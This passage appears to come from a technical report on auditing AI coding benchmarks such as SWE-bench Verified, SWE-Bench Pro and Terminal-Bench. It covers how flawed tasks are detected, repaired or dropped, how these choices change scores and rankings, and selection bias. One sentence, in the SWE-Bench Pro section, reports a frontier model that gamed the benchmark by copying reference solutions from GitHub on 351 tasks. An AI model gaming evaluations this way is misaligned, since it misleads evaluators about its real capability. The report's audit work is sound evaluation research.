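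Reviewing only flagged tasks can also bias the verdicts. Reviewers who know that every task was flagged will probably look harder for problems and count weaker ones as flaws. Having them judge each task before they see the automated analysis reduces this bias, but they still know the task was flagged. Mixing in unflagged tasks without labeling them would help, and would also show how often reviewers call an apparently sound task flawed.

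The bias is most serious when an audit supplies its own labels. *BENCHGUARD* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) tested a model-based auditor on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. It measured recall against 12 defects that the auditor itself had found and the benchmark's authors had confirmed. Any defect the auditor missed in every run was left out of the count, so the measured recall is probably too high. The precision figures cover only the tasks with confirmed defects, so they don't show how often the auditor flags a sound task.

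Reviewing a random sample of unflagged tasks makes it possible to estimate how many flawed tasks an audit missed. Suppose an audit flags 100 of 500 tasks and reviewers confirm that 80 of them are flawed, so its precision is 80%. The reviewers also check 60 of the 400 unflagged tasks and find that three (5%) are flawed. The audit has then missed about 20 flawed tasks (5% of 400), so its recall is about 80/(80 + 20), or 80%, and about 100 of the 500 tasks are flawed.

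These estimates are rough. With three flaws in a sample of 60, the true share among the unflagged tasks could plausibly be from about 2% to 14%. The audit would then have missed between 7 and 55 flawed tasks, and its recall would be between 59% and 92%. Even if the sample had contained no flaws, the audit could still have missed up to about 20 flawed tasks. An auditor who can check only a small sample should report the range.

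### Reading the task compared with examining solutions

Many automated auditors read a task's text and code without looking at any solutions. Aggarwal and Hu describe two built for SWE-bench. SPICE imitates the annotation that OpenAI used to build SWE-bench Verified. On 110 tasks, it matched the annotators' majority label 87.3% of the time for the clarity of the issue, but only 68.5% for the tests. It also rates overly strict and overly weak tests on the same scale, so its label doesn't distinguish them. PAIChecker looks for pull requests that don't match their issues, including tests that require exact values the issue never mentions. It found a mismatch in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

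Tu and colleagues directly tested whether seeing an agent's solution helps BenchGuard, their auditor, find defects in a task. BenchGuard normally reads the task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and description of the software environment. In a second version of the experiment, it also read a program that an agent had written for the task, along with the grading result and log. The table shows how many of the 12 known defects in ScienceAgentBench each model identified exactly.

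| Model | Task only | Task and an agent's program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 |

Four of the five models found more defects when they had an agent's program, and none found fewer. The extra cost was small, for example $10.94 instead of $9.50 for Claude Opus 4.6. A program can reveal a flaw that is hard to notice by reading, such as a grading script that rejects correct results because they are in a different order. But the sample has only 12 defects, and on BixBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, the effect of adding programs varied by model.

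Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison on eight benchmarks, running Auto Benchmark Audit with and without records of agents' runs. The records increased the share of tasks in which it found a major issue by about 8.5 percentage points on average. With only the task definition, it flagged an average of 53% of the major issues it found with the records. Some problems, such as changes in the software environment, appeared only in the runs, while others, such as leaked tests, were easier to find in the task's files.

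The additional findings could be wrong, since an auditor that sees a record of a failed run might invent an excuse for the failure. But when Wang and colleagues checked 25 major issues that the auditor had found in SWE-bench Verified using runs, they fully confirmed 92%. They fully confirmed 73% of the 56 major issues they checked that it had found without runs in 12 benchmarks. The samples come from different benchmarks, so the gap doesn't prove that runs make the auditor more precise.

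Dan and colleagues audited SWE-Bench Pro twice, once by examining the text and once by examining models' failures. These audits also had only 15 flagged tasks in common. A reader who shares the developers' unstated assumptions may not notice that a test is too strict until a reasonable solution fails it.

Reading the specification also keeps auditors from flagging sound tasks just because they are hard. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, records 575 task specifications that models never solved in blind attempts but in which its reviewers found no gaps. An auditor who relied on failure alone would have flagged all 575. The benchmark treats failure as evidence about a task, but never as proof that the task is invalid.

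Having models read the tasks is also cheap, and it can be done before any model has attempted the benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu paid $94 for all the judgments in their main study. It makes sense to have models read every task first and then check their findings against the solution pool. If the judges name an open requirement and otherwise correct solutions fail at exactly that point, the two kinds of evidence support each other. If the judges flag a task but nearly all solutions pass, the flaw may be real but has little effect on current scores, so its review can wait. A person should read tasks that the judges clear but a large cluster of solutions fails, because either the judges have missed a hidden requirement or the models have made the same mistake.

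## Repairing or removing flawed tasks, and what it does to scores

When reviewers confirm that a task is flawed, the benchmark's maintainers can change its tests, specification or gold patch. They can also drop the task, or keep it and publish a second score that excludes it. Most of these choices change what the benchmark measures, so scores from before and after aren't directly comparable.

### Choosing a repair

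If a test requires a detail that the specification leaves open, the maintainers can loosen the test. On django-16667, the new test could accept the submitted date as well as "0-0-0". Models would still have to work out the fix themselves. However, a looser test might also accept wrong solutions, as with pylint-4661, where a patch that stored its data in `/tmp/pylint` would have passed.

The maintainers can instead add the missing requirement to the specification. Adding one sentence to specify that the widget should return "0-0-0" would make django-16667 fair without changing its tests. But this kind of repair can reveal part of the solution. For example, telling models to write a helper called `get_annotation` shows them how the developers structured their fix for pylint-4551.

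Maintainers disagree about whether to add a missing requirement to the specification or loosen the test that checks it. Dan and colleagues, who revised SWE-Bench Pro, keep the tests fixed because weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to Terminal-Bench that more often loosened the tests, because stating what a test checks makes the task easier than its author intended. The better choice probably depends on the requirement. An output format that another program relies on belongs in the specification, since a real user would ask for it. A real user wouldn't ask for a private helper to have a particular name, so the test should stop checking it.

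If the gold patch violates the specification, the maintainers have to correct it. Grades depend only on the tests, so correcting the patch doesn't change scores until the maintainers also recalculate any expected values that came from the old one. The new patch needs careful review because no project has merged and used it.

Dropping a task is cheap and can't introduce a new error into its tests, but the benchmark loses whatever the task measured. Suppose a model scores *s* on the whole benchmark and *t* on the tasks that the maintainers drop, which make up a share *d* of the total. Its score then changes by

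*d*(*s* − *t*) / (1 − *d*).

Dropping the 117 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's panel flagged in SWE-bench Verified would raise the average score of the top 30 submissions from about 75% to 88%.

Dropping a few tasks for technical reasons usually matters much less. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives results for 484 of the 500 tasks, because the other 16 don't run reliably on Epoch's systems. Leaving out those 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on one official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so scores published for the same benchmark can come from different sets of tasks.

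When reviewers can't agree on whether flagged tasks are flawed, it is useful to report a second score that excludes them. The original score stays comparable with older results, and readers can compare the two to see how much the disputed tasks matter. But companies have an incentive to advertise whichever score is higher.

### Testing the repaired tests

A repair can introduce new errors, so maintainers should run the new tests on solutions already known to be correct or wrong. The correct ones should include the gold patch and, where the specification allows several behaviors, a confirmed solution for each. The wrong ones should include the unpatched code, wrong solutions that the old tests accepted, and mutants. Whoever writes the tests shouldn't see all of these solutions, because they could fit the tests to them.

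In the median example, the old tests accept 5 of the 12 solutions. If the maintainers stop requiring `None` for an empty list, all 12 pass, including the two wrong ones. If they also add a test that expects 2.5 for the list [4, 1, 3, 2], those two fail and the other 10 still pass. With only the first change, the pass rate would go from too low to too high.

Checking new tests against a small set of known solutions can miss a problem. If the tests accept 20 independent correct solutions that their writer never saw, their false-rejection rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

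New tests can wrongly reject correct solutions, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They had language models write a test suite for each of the 164 functions in HumanEval+, then ran the suites on 1,560 correct and 904 wrong solutions. The suites caught nearly all the wrong solutions but rejected 58% to 92% of the correct ones, depending on the model. Most often, the model had chosen a sensible input but worked out the wrong expected result.

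Chen and colleagues then discarded every suite that rejected a known correct solution. This left only 5% to 39% of the suites, which rejected 5% or less of the other correct solutions. Chen and colleagues repaired many of the discarded suites by running the reference solution on the model's inputs and replacing the wrong expected results with the solution's outputs. For Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and those suites still caught 95% of the wrong solutions.

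The 5% figure is somewhat optimistic because two Qwen models wrote the correct solutions, and several of the test writers were also Qwen models. On solutions from other model families, the filtered or repaired suites rejected about 6% to 16% of the correct ones. The models also wrote the tests in one pass, without reasoning first. With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.8's suites accepted 79% of the correct solutions, up from 49%, although GPT-5.1's didn't improve.

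Checking against one correct solution works well for these functions because most of them have only one correct output for each input. The same check wouldn't reveal the flaw in django-16667, because that task's test accepts the gold patch. Copying expected results from the gold patch would also turn its arbitrary choices into requirements. So for repository tasks, some of the known correct solutions must differ from the gold patch wherever the specification allows it. The wrong solutions are needed too, because a quarter of Mistral 7B's suites that passed the check accepted every solution.

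### The repairs to SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and dropped 89, which left 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. They counted each task once, under the defect that its main edit addressed.

| Defect | Repaired | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
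| The tests check an unstated requirement | 119 | 22 |
| The tests are too weak or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading script or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 repaired tasks make up two thirds of the benchmark, but not all of them had wrong tests. For 223 tasks, only the grading files changed, for example so that a script ran the relevant tests instead of all the repository's tests. The 15 repairs in the last category fixed no defect. Contradictions, unstated requirements and insufficient tests together account for 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of it is broken.

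Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the flagged tasks. Under their rule, the instructions must state any behavior that the gold patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the gold patch implements it. On the vuls task, for example, the new instructions require removing the `.app` extension. When the tests were at fault, the engineers generally set the task aside. One such task, from the flipt project, calls for a cache, but its tests cover only the error handling, so a cache that never stores anything would pass.

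For each edited set of instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution. Dan and colleagues kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass is good evidence that the instructions are sufficient, though one engineer could match an unstated detail by luck.

The overall effect on scores is uncertain because Dan and colleagues don't compare the same systems on the full old and new versions. The best score on the old version had reached 80.3% by July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the new one. Dropping tasks can explain at most 11 points of that difference, because a model that had resolved 587 of the 731 old tasks and failed all 89 dropped ones would score 587/642, or 91%. The rest of the difference must come from the repairs, better models or other changes in how the benchmark runs.

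The evidence for some of the repairs is more direct. The old grading script couldn't install its tests if a model had edited a file that the tests also change. This caused 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail, and no runs fail this way with the new script. No configuration had solved the vuls task before its instructions changed, but all five systems tested afterwards solved it.

Blocking access to leaked solutions, by contrast, lowered scores. While internet access was still open, one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those still passed after Dan and colleagues blocked the site. A separate project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, revised 102 tasks and also blocked websites that host code. Dan and colleagues report that with leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while 15 failures became passes. Maintainers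 who repair tasks and block leaks at the same time should measure the two effects separately, because two large effects could mostly cancel out and leave only a small net change.

### The repairs to Terminal-Bench

Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the repaired version as Terminal-Bench 2.1. In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions and tests disagreed. In 12, something the task depended on, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since the task was released. Eight had environment problems, such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one defect.

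They then ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking, and the Spearman rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958. On the 28 repaired tasks, the average pass rate rose from about 35% to 48%, which adds roughly 4 points to the average score on all 89 tasks.

Five tasks account for most of the increase. Their old tests had often rejected valid solutions. The pass rate on one of them, `polyglot-c-py`, rose from 5% to 80%. Repairs also lowered some pass rates. The tests for `overfull-hbox` had accepted wrong answers because a faulty environment left them without the correct data to compare against. After the repair, its pass rate fell from 53% to 37%.

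*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports how scores on ScienceAgentBench changed after its maintainers repaired defects that BenchGuard had helped to find. Four of the five published results rose by 0.3 to 2 points, and one fell by 1.9. The paper recommends that a person approve each repair, because a repair changes what the benchmark grades.

### Why scores can change more than ranks

A repair reverses the order of two models only if it changes their scores by different amounts and the difference is larger than the gap between them. If model A leads model B by *g* points, and a repair adds *x* points to A's score and *y* to B's, then B overtakes A only if

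*y* − *x* > *g*.

Repairing a test that rejects nearly every correct solution helps every model that can solve the task, so it mainly raises scores overall. The Terminal-Bench comparison also included models as different as Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.5, and uneven gains rarely closed the gaps between them. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and a fairer test doesn't help an agent that can't solve the task.

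If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests counted as resolving its task, each of the top 19 submissions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard would gain 33 to 54 tasks, or 7 to 11 percentage points. Only 27 tasks separated first place from nineteenth, so these unequal gains would change the ranking. Atlassian's Rovo Dev, for example, would rise from sixth place to second.

Stronger tests can also change how models rank, because some models' accepted solutions contain more errors than others'. This is probably why the tests that Yu and colleagues generated with SWE-ABS lowered the rank correlation to 0.82.

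### How dropping tasks can favor some models

An auditor who uses models' failures to decide which tasks to drop can give those models an advantage. Suppose models A and B each solve 80 of 100 sound tasks. Both fail the same 10 tasks, and each fails 10 that the other solves. The auditor looks only at A's failures and mistakenly drops half of them, five that both models failed and five that only A failed. A now scores 80/90, or 89%, while B scores 75/90, or 83%.

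Careful review would prevent these mistakes, but it wouldn't remove all the bias. If some flawed tests reject only model A's solutions and others reject only model B's, an auditor who sees only A's failures will repair only the first kind. The failure audit of SWE-Bench Pro used only Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so it could have missed tests that reject other models' usual approaches. The effect on V2 is probably limited, because most of the flags came from an audit that didn't run any models, and a later review covered the whole set.

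Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured the bias from keeping only tasks that few models on a panel can solve. One model's result affects the decision only when the other models' results leave a task right at the threshold, and the task is then kept only if that model fails it. Being on the panel can therefore lower a model's score but never raise it, compared with having an outside model in its place. Under the opposite rule, which drops tasks that models fail, being on the panel can only help a model's score.

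On BigCodeBench, being on the panel lowered a model's score by about 4.1 points when the panel had eight models and by 0.4 points when it had 96. The bias also affected results that weren't used in the selection. When Li scored the eight-model panel's members on a different version of the prompts, they still lost 1.2 points. When four of the eight models came from one product line, the other models in that line scored about 0.7 points lower than they did with a more varied panel.

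The 51-task Hard subset of SWE-Bench Pro V2 consists of tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. If the ranking on that subset includes those five families, their scores may be slightly too low compared with those of other families.

The simplest remedy is to exclude from the pool the models that the benchmark will rank. But the auditor may need strong models in the pool, because their solutions reveal flaws that weaker models' solutions do not. The auditor can then split the models into two halves by developer, use one half to choose the tasks, score only the other half, and then swap the halves.

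Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used this design on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They kept the half of the questions on which model families differed least after adjusting for ability. The overall rankings changed little, but many close pairs switched order. Among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% switched on four of the benchmarks, compared with typically 11% to 25% when the questions kept were a random half of similar difficulty. Zheng and Yang weren't looking for flawed questions, and an audit would usually drop fewer tasks. Even so, a lead of less than one point may depend on which tasks the maintainers keep.

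An auditor can also hide the models' names from reviewers and require the reviewers to justify every dropped task from the specification. Repairing a task instead of dropping it helps because a model that already solved it keeps the credit. To check for remaining bias, the auditor can repeat the selection, leaving out one model family at a time, and see whether that family's rank changes.

### Publishing an audit trail

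Readers can judge these decisions only if the maintainers publish them. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would explain how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests check, what they did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also show a score for that part.

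Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings about SWE-Bench Pro but not its labels for individual tasks. Other researchers therefore can't dispute particular decisions or calculate scores that exclude the tasks OpenAI considered broken.

When benchmark maintainers use models' results to help decide which tasks to keep, Li recommends that they also publish the models' names, the selection rule and each model's result on each task. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases with a public record of changes, partly because software and websites keep changing after a benchmark's release. Anyone who reports a score should then include the version number.

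Publishing a list of hidden requirements could help developers train models to pass the tests. This adds little risk for benchmarks whose tests are already public, such as SWE-bench. If the tests are private, the maintainers can publish the type of flaw and the decision for each task, and withhold the exact requirements until they retire that version of the benchmark.
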